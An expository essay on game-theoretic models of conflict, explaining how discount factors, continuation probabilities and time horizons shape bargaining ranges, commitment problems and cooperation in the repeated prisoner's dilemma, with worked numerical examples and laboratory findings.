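# How time horizons and discounting affect willingness to compromise in conflict

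## Time horizons, discount factors and the choice between settling and fighting

Two agents that want the same thing can divide it or fight over it, and either can also try to cut the other off or destroy it. Game theorists and political scientists study how this choice depends on how far ahead an agent's objective reaches and how much the agent discounts later payoffs. The agents in this literature are mostly states, rebel groups and subjects in laboratory experiments, but the models assume only that an agent has an objective and makes choices.

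A common view holds that patience makes peace more likely. This view rests on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A player who expects many more rounds has reason to cooperate, because the other player can retaliate in later rounds. Researchers call this influence of future interaction on present choices the shadow of the future.

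*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) presents a model in which a long shadow has the opposite effect. Two adversaries compete for a prize in every period. They can settle, but the settlement lasts only while both keep spending on arms. Fighting destroys part of that period's prize and permanently eliminates the loser, so the winner gets the whole prize in every later period. The more the adversaries value those later periods, the more attractive fighting becomes, and above a critical level of patience they fight. In a laboratory version, subjects also chose conflict more often when further rounds were likely, and the difference was clearest in comparison with a single-round game.

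McBride and Skaperdas say their result contrasts with the usual intuition but does not contradict it. A destroyed rival cannot retaliate in the next round, as a cheated player in a prisoner's dilemma can. Patient players give more weight to later periods, which may bring a rival's retaliation or a prize they no longer have to share.

### The discount factor

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. An agent with δ = 0.9 is indifferent between 9 today and 10 next period. More patient agents have a higher δ. Economists often express the same attitude as a discount rate ρ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so δ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11% per period. The value of δ depends on the length of the period, so an agent with δ = 0.9 per year has a δ of about 0.991 per month.

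Under exponential discounting, every further period of delay multiplies the weight by δ again. A payoff k periods away has weight δᵏ, and an agent that expects payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on tries to maximise

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Paul Samuelson proposed this form in 1937, and Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a set of axioms in 1960. Neither claimed that people actually choose this way. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that Samuelson called the assumption "completely arbitrary", and that economists adopted it largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. Their review of the experiments found that virtually every assumption behind the model fails in at least some situations, and that estimates of people's discount rates differ enormously between and even within studies. According to Streich and Levy (2007),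 in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, political scientists nevertheless adopted the standard model with little further thought about how actors trade the present against the future. A δ in a model of war is therefore hardly ever a measured quantity, and is best read as a way to explore what would happen if an agent cared more about the future.

Exponential discounting is convenient because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. This does not hold for an agent with present bias, who gives extra weight to the present period over all later ones. A limitation that matters for conflict is that exponential discounting simply adds up the periods, so it treats a steady income and a wildly fluctuating one as equally good whenever their discounted totals match.

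Many of the results about settling and fighting turn on the value of receiving 1 in every period, starting now and never ending. Call it V. Then V = 1 + δ + δ² + …, and everything after the first term is the same stream delayed by one period, so V = 1 + δV. Solving for V gives 1/(1 − δ). The value climbs steeply as δ approaches 1:

| δ | Discount rate ρ | Value of 1 in every period | Weight of a payoff ten periods away |
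|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 4 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 0.90 |

The last column also gives the share of the stream's value that arrives after the first ten periods. This share is almost zero for the agent with δ = 0.5 and about nine tenths for the agent with δ = 0.99.

Totals of such different sizes are awkward to compare, so theorists often multiply them by (1 − δ). The result is the per-period average, the constant payoff that would be worth as much as the original stream if received every period. A single payment of 10 today has a per-period average of 5 at δ = 0.5, 1 at δ = 0.9 and 0.1 at δ = 0.99. A payment of 1 in every period has an average of 1 whatever δ is.

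### The chance that the interaction continues

An agent may also give less weight to a later payoff because the agent might never receive it. John Rae, who began the economic study of such choices in 1834, observed that people in safe occupations and healthy countries tend to be frugal, while soldiers and sailors spend what they have. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and reserve "time preference" for preferring utility sooner rather than later.

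Time horizons and discount factors are hard to tell apart mathematically. Suppose that after each period the interaction continues with probability s and otherwise ends. The chance that it is still running k periods later is sᵏ, so a payoff of 1 per period has an expected total of 1 + s + s² + …, which is 1/(1 − s). An agent that does not discount but faces a continuation probability of 0.9 therefore chooses as if its discount factor were 0.9 and the interaction were certain to last forever. If the agent also discounts by a factor δ each period, its effective discount factor is δs. With δ = 0.95 and s = 0.9, the effective factor is 0.855, and a payoff of 1 per period is worth about 6.9, compared with 20 if the interaction were certain to continue.

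Experimenters rely on this equivalence because they cannot run an infinite game in a laboratory. Instead, they use a random draw after each round to decide whether there will be another. But the equivalence holds only if players maximise expected utility and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount they can expect. Risk-averse players value a game of uncertain length at less than its expected total, because the second hundred dollars adds less for them than the first. *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games* proposes avoiding this problem by paying subjects for the last round only. The chance that the game ends exactly k periods after the first is (1 − s)sᵏ, so the expected payment equals the per-period average of the stream. Because each player receives only one payment, attitudes to risk no longer affect the weight given to each round. Paying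 for one round drawn at random works less well, because only long games have later rounds and so early rounds get too much weight. In the paper's experiment, however, the ordinary method of paying for every round seemed to do best at making subjects look ahead.

People may also respond differently to shrinking payoffs than to the chance that a game will end. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma with the discount factor fixed at 0.75. In the standard version, each round led to another with probability 0.75, giving four expected rounds. In another version, the first four rounds were certain, but each was worth a quarter less than the one before. Random stopping began only after those rounds, giving seven expected rounds. A risk-neutral player has no reason to treat these games differently. Subjects cooperated most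 in the standard version. More of them defected throughout in the version with shrinking payoffs, although cooperation within a match was steadier. Fréchette and Yuksel call the differences in response slight. It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the shrinking payoffs, because that version lasts longer, and across the treatments defection rose with the expected length of play even when the discount factor was unchanged.

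For the study of conflict, the difference in meaning between a discount factor and a continuation probability matters more than these laboratory effects. A discount factor belongs to an agent, so two rivals can have different ones, while a continuation probability belongs to their interaction and can change with what they do. Payoffs stop when a laboratory game stops, but if a rivalry ends because one side has destroyed the other, the survivor goes on receiving payoffs. An agent can therefore be nearly certain that it will not face its rival again and still care a great deal about the future. This means that the chance of meeting again cannot simply stand in for δ in models that allow elimination (conflict after which the loser can never compete, bargain or retaliate again).

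### What "time horizon" runs together

Writers on international politics often say that a leader has a short time horizon. Krebs and Rapport (2012), in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons*, distinguish three things the phrase can refer to: the discount factor, the value the leader places on the future good, and how far ahead the leader looks.

A small example shows why it is useful to separate the discount factor, the valuation and the time horizon. A settlement requires an agent to give up something it values at 10 now and brings 2 units of some good in every later year. An agent with δ = 0.9 that values each unit at 1 and looks ahead without limit values the later gain at 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18, so it accepts. Each of the following changes, made alone, leads it to refuse. The gain is worth only 8 if δ is 0.8, 9 if the agent values each unit half as much, and about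 7.4 if its objective counts only the next five years.

The three agents would respond differently to a better offer, though an observer who sees only their refusals may attribute all three to impatience. An extra 20 units in the tenth year would be enough to persuade the impatient agent and the one that values the good less. No payment in that year, however large, would persuade the agent that stops counting after five years, because it needs its gains to arrive within those five years.

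Economists drew some of these distinctions long ago. As Frederick and colleagues explain, Irving Fisher made clear in 1930 that a person's observed willingness to trade consumption this year for consumption next year reflects both impatience and how much the person will already have next year. Someone who expects to be rich next year has less use for extra consumption then, even without being impatient. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote in 1889 of future "wants that never come to mind at all", which is closer to a limit on how far ahead a person looks than to a low weight on the future wants the person does consider.

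In the narrow sense, a time horizon is the point beyond which payoffs don't count toward an agent's objective. Agents with different horizons can still value the same stream of payoffs equally. For example, an agent with a discount factor of δ = 1 and a ten-period horizon values a payoff of 1 in each period at 10, and so does an agent with δ = 0.9 and no horizon. The first agent gives the tenth period full weight and the eleventh none, while the second gives each period 10% less weight than the one before. The two can therefore disagree about payoffs that vary over time.

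### The bargaining range

The usual starting point for explaining why anyone fights is the single-period model in *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995). Two agents, A and B, dispute a good of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability q and B wins it otherwise, and fighting costs them cA and cB whatever the outcome. War is therefore a costly lottery, worth q − cA to A and 1 − q − cB to B if both are risk-neutral.

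Suppose instead that they settle, with A getting the share x and B the rest. A prefers this to fighting if x is greater than q − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − q − cB, or equivalently if x is less than q + cB. Every division between q − cA and q + cB therefore leaves both better off than fighting. These divisions form the bargaining range, whose width is cA + cB, the total cost of fighting to both sides.

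Fearon illustrates the point with two sides dividing $100. Either side can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The split need not be fair. If A wins with probability 0.7 and fighting costs A 0.1 and B 0.15 of the total, both prefer to settle when A's share is between 0.6 and 0.85. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it will ask for 0.85.

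In the model, the costs of fighting are expressed as fractions of the good's value. Damage of $20 to each side is 0.2 of a good worth $100 but only 0.02 of a good worth $1,000, so at even odds the bargaining range shrinks from 0.3–0.7 to 0.48–0.52. The range never disappears, however valuable the good becomes. Risk aversion widens it, and would create a range even if fighting cost nothing, because a risk-averse side prefers a certain half of the good to an even chance of all or nothing.

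Fearon uses this result to argue that an expected net gain from fighting on both sides is not enough to explain war, as many scholars had thought. In the $100 example, each side expects to gain $30 from fighting, yet they should still settle. He asks why rational agents fail to reach a deal before the war that would leave both better off than fighting. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose something so wasteful.

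He accepts three answers:

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to misrepresent them in order to get a better deal.
- Commitment problems: a deal would help both sides, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later and cannot credibly promise otherwise, as when a rising power cannot bind itself to modest demands.
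- Indivisible goods: the disputed thing may admit only a few outcomes, none of which falls inside the bargaining range.

He finds the last of these the least convincing. Rivals can usually add side payments, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. When they do not, domestic politics is more often the obstacle than the nature of the disputed good.

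The historical evidence for private information as a cause of war is clearer. If each side in the $100 example is sure of winning, each demands at least $80 and no split satisfies both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150 percent. Japan had better intelligence but could not usefully share it. The Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's army, and seeing its plans would have helped them resist. But fighting should clear up such disagreements, and McBride and Skaperdas point out that civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average. That is a long time to keep misjudging an opponent, and they take it as a reason to look to commitment problems.

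The future affects the choice to fight most directly through commitment problems, because the promise in doubt is about later periods. A longer time horizon does not always make such a promise easier to believe. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Both would gain from a truce, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeating the encounter does not help, however long they expect to live, because a gunslinger who keeps the truce and gets shot cannot retaliate in the next round.

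## How the horizon changes the weight of conflict costs

Patience can favour a truce or a war, depending on which of them costs more now and brings more later. Suppose that one course of action leaves an agent worse off than the alternative by C in the first period and better off by D in every later period. C is the upfront sacrifice and D is the later gain. The gains start one period from now, so their present value is

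δD + δ²D + δ³D + … = δD/(1 − δ)

The course is worth taking when this exceeds C. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns the condition into δD > C − δC, and collecting the terms with δ gives

δ > C/(C + D)

If C is 3 and D is 1, the threshold is 0.75. An agent with δ = 0.7 values the later gains at about 2.3 and refuses, while one with δ = 0.8 values them at 4 and accepts. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine makes the same calculation.

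A limited time horizon makes the condition stricter. With the same C and D, an agent with δ = 0.9 accepts only if its objective covers at least four later periods, and an agent with δ = 0.8 accepts only if it covers at least seven. At δ = 0.75 or below, the agent refuses no matter how many periods its objective covers.

Patience favours whichever course requires a sacrifice now for later gains, which can be either fighting or restraint. Suppose an attack would lower an agent's payoff by 3 this period and raise it by 1 in every later period. The agent attacks if its discount factor, δ, is above 0.75. Now suppose that cheating a partner would raise the agent's payoff by 3 this period but end a cooperation worth 1 in every later period. The agent keeps the agreement if its δ is above 0.75. An agent with δ = 0.9 would launch the attack and keep the agreement, while an agent with δ = 0.5 would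 not attack but would cheat its partner.

When the outcome of a fight is uncertain, D is an average over victory and defeat. An agent that already gets half of a good, and would win all of it with probability 0.5, gains nothing on average by fighting, so D is zero and no amount of patience makes the sacrifice worthwhile. D is positive only if the agent's chance of winning is greater than its share in peace, or if peace has running costs that victory would end, such as the arms spending in McBride and Skaperdas's model.

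### Costs that fall once

Fearon extends his single-period model to a dispute that never ends. The good yields 1 in every period. The winner of a war takes all of it from then on, and each side bears the cost of fighting only once. A's expected value from war is therefore q/(1 − δ) − cA, where q is again A's chance of winning. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives the per-period average, q − cA(1 − δ). A settlement that gives A the share x in every period averages x for A, so both sides prefer it to war if x lies between q − cA(1 − δ) and q + cB(1 − δ).

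Take two equal agents, each of which would pay 0.4 once to fight. War has a per-period value of 0.5 − 0.4(1 − δ) to each:

| δ | Total value of the good | Per-period value of war to each side | Bargaining range for A's share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.496 | 0.496 to 0.504 | 0.008 |

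The damage is the same in every row, so settling always saves the two agents a combined 0.8. But they compare this saving with a future worth 1 in the top row and 100 in the bottom row. Greater patience therefore narrows the range just as a more valuable good does.

The threat of one-off damage is also a weaker bargaining tool against a patient rival. If A can make take-it-or-leave-it demands, it can get 0.9 of the good from a rival that cares only about the present, but at most 0.504 from a rival with δ = 0.99. Each side's patience affects only the smallest share that side will accept. If A has δ = 0.99 and B has δ = 0.5, both sides will accept any split that gives A between 0.496 and 0.7, and most of these splits favour A.

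### Damage that lasts

The bargaining range shrinks toward zero only if the costs of war are temporary. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the political scientist Robert Powell describes a disadvantage of models in which war destroys only part of the current period's good: the cost of fighting goes to zero as the players become more patient. In his own model, war destroys everything the good would yield in the current period and a share of what it would yield later. If the good yields 1 per period and the lasting loss is a fifth, the bargaining range is 1 wide at δ = 0, 0.28 at δ = 0.9 and 0.208 at δ = 0.99, and it never falls below 0.2.

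Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, simplifies further by making all of the damage permanent. If war permanently destroys a fifth of the good, each of two equal agents expects half of the remaining four fifths, or 0.4 per period. Both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war, whatever the discount factor δ is. Patience raises the value of the peaceful future and the value of what war would destroy by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Relative to everything else at stake, permanent damage such as poisoned land therefore matters as much to a patient agent as to an impatient one, whereas temporary damage such as a burnt harvest matters less to the patient agent.

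Most wars fall somewhere between these cases. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, model a war that lasts T periods and costs each side something in every one of them. A cost of 1 per period for T periods has a per-period average of 1 − δᵀ over the whole future:

| δ | Cost lasting one period | Cost lasting ten periods | Cost that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1 |
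| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |

An agent with a yearly discount factor of δ = 0.5 treats a ten-year war as practically endless. With δ = 0.99, the same war accounts for only about a tenth of the total weight the agent gives to the future.

An agent's own destruction is a permanent cost, even if the fighting lasts a single day. In Powell's 2006 model, the eliminated side gets nothing in any later period, so patience does not make the loss less important. But the winner's gain is also permanent, so the risk of elimination widens the bargaining range only when elimination destroys some of the value and the loser therefore loses more than the winner gains.

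Suppose each of the two equal agents also has an income of 0.3 per period, which the loser of a war forfeits and the winner cannot seize. With one-off costs of 0.4 as before, the range at δ = 0.99 is 0.308 wide instead of 0.008. A risk that war destroys both sides has the same effect. For risk-neutral agents, a one in five chance of mutual destruction is equivalent to the certain and permanent loss of a fifth of the good.

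### Why patience alone does not cause war

With one-off costs, the bargaining range narrows as δ rises but stays open at every δ below 1. At δ = 1 the totals are infinite and cannot be compared. Fearon shows that in his model of a never-ending dispute, there are always divisions that both sides would prefer to war if they could rely on them in every period. Patient agents therefore have no reason to fight if the dispute does not change, they agree about the odds of winning, and they can divide the good as they like. A coming shift in power can give them a reason, because one side may later want to renegotiate.

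Spaniel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for wars that take time. In their model, each side holds some share of the good until the war ends, when the winner takes all of it. If both sides have the same discount factor δ, a settlement acceptable to both exists however long the war lasts. Unequal patience makes no difference if wars end at once, but if the war is long, there may be no settlement that both sides would accept.

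For example, suppose that A would win a ten-year war with probability 0.9 but would hold only 0.1 of the good while it lasted. Fighting costs each side 0.1 per year. If both have δ = 0.95, war is worth 0.54 per period to A and 0.38 to B, so they can settle. If B's δ is 0.8 instead, war is worth 0.72 to B, because B cares mostly about the ten years in which it would hold 0.9 of the good. The two sides then can't settle, because together they require 1.26 and the whole good is worth only 1.

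Both sides would still gain from an agreement that let B keep its large share for ten years and then gave A most of the good. But after ten years B would rather fight than give up that share, so A has no reason to accept. Spaniel and colleagues compare this with the Tamil Tigers, who lost their war against the Sri Lankan government but ran a de facto state with its own courts for more than two decades. They also point to Vietnam, where the United States could keep South Vietnam in existence by fighting, while North Vietnam was prepared to wait. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Spaniel and colleagues note that the result conflicts with the idea that bargaining fails because both sides are patient, since in their model the gap in patience is what matters.

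### Less room for other obstacles

Patience does not close the bargaining range by itself, but other factors can close a narrow range more easily. Fearon makes this point about first-strike advantages, which narrow the range because each side needs a better deal to give up the chance of attacking first. He suggests that these advantages rarely cause war alone but make private information and indivisible goods more dangerous. He argues that in 1914 European leaders believed so strongly in the advantage of striking first that relatively few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

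When war has one-off costs and attacking first brings an advantage, patience can prevent a settlement. Suppose A would win with probability 0.55 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. This advantage narrows the bargaining range by 0.1. Two equal agents with one-off costs of 0.4 each can still settle at δ = 0.5, where the range was 0.4 wide before this reduction, but not at δ = 0.9, where it was 0.08. They can no longer settle once δ exceeds 0.875. Mutual optimism has the same effect if each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.55. If war instead permanently destroys a fifth of the good, neither obstacle alone eliminates the range at any δ.

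Private information can lead to war even when both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.6 and a strong B with probability 0.4, and fighting imposes a one-time cost of 0.4 on each side. A can make a modest demand that even a strong B would accept, which gives A 0.4 + 0.4(1 − δ). Or A can make a larger demand that only a weak B would accept, and fight if B is strong, which gives A 0.5 on average. The modest demand is better for A when δ is below 0.75. Above that, A makes the larger demand, and war follows half of the time.

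More patience raises the risk of war when A is uncertain about strength, but not when A is uncertain only about B's one-off cost of fighting. Suppose the odds are known to be even, but B's cost may be either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. As δ rises, these costs and the difference between them shrink in proportion, so patience does not change A's choice. If A's own cost is 0.4, A makes the modest demand at every δ below 1, and if its own cost is 0.1, it gambles at every δ below 1.

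These examples allow A a single offer, but patience may be more favourable to peace when the two sides can keep bargaining. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) analyse bargaining with offers and counteroffers under private information. They find that peaceful agreement is a possible equilibrium as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. They conclude that private information leads to war only when combined with factors associated with impatience, such as a leader's political vulnerability at home or tactics that reward a quick strike. Their result does not rule out other equilibria in which patient states fight.

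Goods that are hard to divide become more of a problem as the range narrows. Suppose A and B dispute two indivisible provinces of equal value, and A would win a war with probability 0.6. With one-off costs of 0.4, both accept one province each if δ is below 0.75. Above that, A would rather fight than take only one province, and B would rather fight than give up both.

Powell argued in 2006 that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds as a war and save the cost of fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. When the costs of fighting are one-off, patience makes refusing more tempting. In an even dispute over a single indivisible good, the loser of the draw gets nothing if it accepts the result, while fighting would be worth 0.1 per period to it at δ = 0 and almost 0.5 at δ = 0.99.

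Taking turns is easier for patient agents. If the same two agents hold the good in alternate periods, the one that goes second gets a per-period average of δ/(1 + δ). When δ is between 0.25 and 1, this is more than it would get by fighting. Below 0.25, it would rather fight than wait.

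## How the threat of retaliation makes patient agents cooperate

When two rivals take turns with a good, whoever holds it will hand it over only if they expect to lose more later by keeping it than they would gain now. The threat of retaliation can create that expected loss. Game theorists usually study this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means to cheat. Four payoffs define the game:

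- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S, and common values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these values, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

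### The threshold

Suppose the game has no known last round and both players follow a strategy called grim trigger. They cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on they defect in every round. A player who keeps cooperating gets R every round, worth R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms with δ gives

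δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and that the other player answers any defection by defecting forever. Cooperating is then worth at least as much as defecting when the discount factor δ is 0.5 or higher. At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

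Cooperation involves the same trade-off as before between an upfront sacrifice and a later gain. A player who cooperates gives up C = T − R now and gains D = R − P in every later round. Since C + D = T − P, the threshold C/(C + D) becomes (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold rises with the temptation to cheat and falls as mutual defection gets worse.

The threat is credible because once one player is going to defect in every round, the other can do no better than defect too. The players' strategies form what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by changing strategy at any point, even after someone has cheated.

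Milder retaliation deters cheating only if players are more patient. If players return to cooperation after two rounds of punishment, a player who cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so δ must be at least 0.62 to deter cheating. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. Someone who cheats a tit-for-tat player once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so δ must be at least 0.67.

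The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the late 1970s and early 1980s with tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat beat far more elaborate rules. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes it as nice because it starts by cooperating, retaliatory because it punishes defection at once, and forgiving because it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod argued that self-interested agents can come to cooperate without a central authority if they are likely enough to meet again.

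### What patience makes possible

Game theorists knew by the 1950s that repeating a game could support many outcomes that a single round could not. Nobody had published the result, so they called it the folk theorem. James Friedman proved a version in 1971. He showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more on average than an equilibrium of the single-round game, because they can threaten to return to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this to outcomes that give each player more than the minimum the others can force on it, with an extra technical condition when there are more than two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, both results set the same threshold, P, the payoff from mutual defection, because a player who always defects gets at least that much.

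These theorems show that patient players can cooperate, but they don't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. Patience also makes some very unequal arrangements possible. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A defects in every other round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. Over many rounds, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this if its δ is above about 0.84, because 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. A less patient B would defect in a round when A cooperates, so here B's patience allows A to exploit it.

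More patience does not remove the bad outcomes. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), points to a proof that the set of equilibrium payoffs never shrinks as the discount factor δ rises, as long as players can coordinate on a public random signal. Bargaining determines which of the many possible deals the players enforce.

### When retaliation fails

Cooperation requires each player's δ to meet the threshold. If A has δ = 0.9 and B has δ = 0.3, B will cheat even though A threatens to defect forever. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to cooperate either.

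To retaliate, the cheated player must also survive, unlike the loser in McBride and Skaperdas's model, and must notice the defection. If the victim discovers it only after k rounds, the cheat collects T for k rounds instead of one, and the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when discovery takes two rounds and to 0.87 when it takes five. If players mistake cooperation for defection in one round out of twenty, a pair using grim trigger will cooperate for only about twenty rounds on average before retaliating forever. Two tit-for-tat players can get stuck in a cycle of retaliation after one accidental defection. A more generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes lets a defection pass, which can break the cycle but also reduces the expected punishment for cheating.

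Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cite an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette in which subjects cooperated more when they received more accurate signals about each other's actions. It also helps to know whom to punish. According to Dal Bó, John Duffy and Jack Ochs found 55% cooperation when pairs stayed together with a continuation probability of 0.9, but only 6% when subjects changed partners after every round. Still, Camera and Casari, in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, found experimentally that groups of anonymous strangers who interacted indefinitely could sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing defectors raised it significantly.

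The calculation also assumes that the payoffs stay the same. If A grows stronger and would get 2 from mutual defection instead of 1, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If A would get 3 or more, retaliation no longer deters it at any δ below 1.

### Trusting the other player to cooperate

Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, a player has to believe that the other will cooperate too. Suppose the other player will either use grim trigger or always defect. Against a constant defector, cooperating in the first round gets the player 0 instead of 1, a loss that occurs only once. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating gains more as δ rises. At δ = 0.9, it yields a total discounted payoff of 30, compared with 14 for defecting. The gain is 16, so cooperation is worth trying if the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least 1 in 17.

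| δ | Value of cooperating with a grim-trigger player | Value of defecting against one | Lowest chance of meeting a cooperator that makes cooperation worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 6% |

Patience therefore helps even after δ has passed the threshold for equilibrium, because players need less trust in each other. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better choice against someone equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. This requires

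δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

or 0.6 with the usual payoffs. The condition includes S, the payoff from being cheated, which does not appear in the threshold for grim trigger. A player who fears being cheated may thus refuse to cooperate even when both players are patient enough to keep an agreement.

### Laboratory tests

Early experiments gave conflicting results. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan reported in 1978 that first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the probability of another round increased from about 0.1 to 0.9. In their 1983 study, the rate was 18% at the lowest probability, 37% at 0.5 and 29% at the highest. Their subjects played against a programmed strategy instead of each other, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

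Dal Bó designed a cleaner test with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played anonymously by computer, never played two games with the same partner and earned money in proportion to their points. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die decided after each round whether the game would continue, with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other half, the students knew that they would play one, two or four rounds, which matched the expected lengths of the games with random endings. If subjects cooperate just because a game is long, both kinds of session should produce similar results. But if they cooperate because they fear retaliation, a known last round should reduce cooperation.

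After subjects had played a few games, they cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games, 27% of the time at a continuation probability of 0.5 and about 38% of the time at 0.75. The comparison with fixed lengths also supported the retaliation argument:

| Game | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation probability 0.75 | 46% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 11% |

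In games that subjects knew would last four rounds, cooperation by the last round was about as low as in a single-round game. Subjects cooperated less than in randomly ending games from the first round, which suggests that they anticipated the low cooperation at the end. When Dal Bó separately asked people to estimate how long randomly ending games would last, 93% gave the correct length or a lower one, so overestimates are unlikely to explain the difference.

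He also tested the threshold by using two sets of payoffs at a continuation probability of 0.5. In one, T, R and P were 100, 65 and 35, which puts the threshold at 35/65, or 0.54. In the other, they were 100, 75 and 45, which puts it at 25/55, or 0.45. Both players cooperated in only 3% of rounds when the threshold was just above the continuation probability, compared with 19% when it was just below. A fairly small change in payoffs therefore shifted the students' behavior in the predicted direction. But 19% is far from full cooperation, and even at a continuation probability of 0.75, where both sets of payoffs allow mutual cooperation, both players defected in almost half of all rounds.

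These subjects could not destroy each other, they saw every defection, and their payoffs did not change. Most of the obstacles to retaliation were therefore absent, and what remained was the problem of trusting each other to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette studied whether people learn to solve it. In their experiment, 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. Across all games, first-round cooperation was as follows:

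| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium threshold | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Risk-dominance threshold | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cooperation at continuation probability 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| Cooperation at continuation probability 0.75 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

Cooperation stayed low when the continuation probability was below the threshold at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, even if cooperation was an equilibrium. The differences between games grew as players gained experience. When cooperation was not an equilibrium, the first-round cooperation rate fell from 29% in games that began within a session's first ten rounds to about 6% in games that began after more than a hundred rounds. Over the same span, the rate fell from 31% to 22% when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% when cooperation was both. However, three of the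 nine sessions in that last group ended with less cooperation than they started with.

Subjects were also more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so and, in most treatments, if their previous game had been long. Two groups with the same δ can therefore develop different habits. The experiment gives little evidence that people retaliate by using grim trigger. Always defecting and tit-for-tat together accounted for about 80% of play by experienced subjects, and grim trigger's estimated share was not statistically significant.

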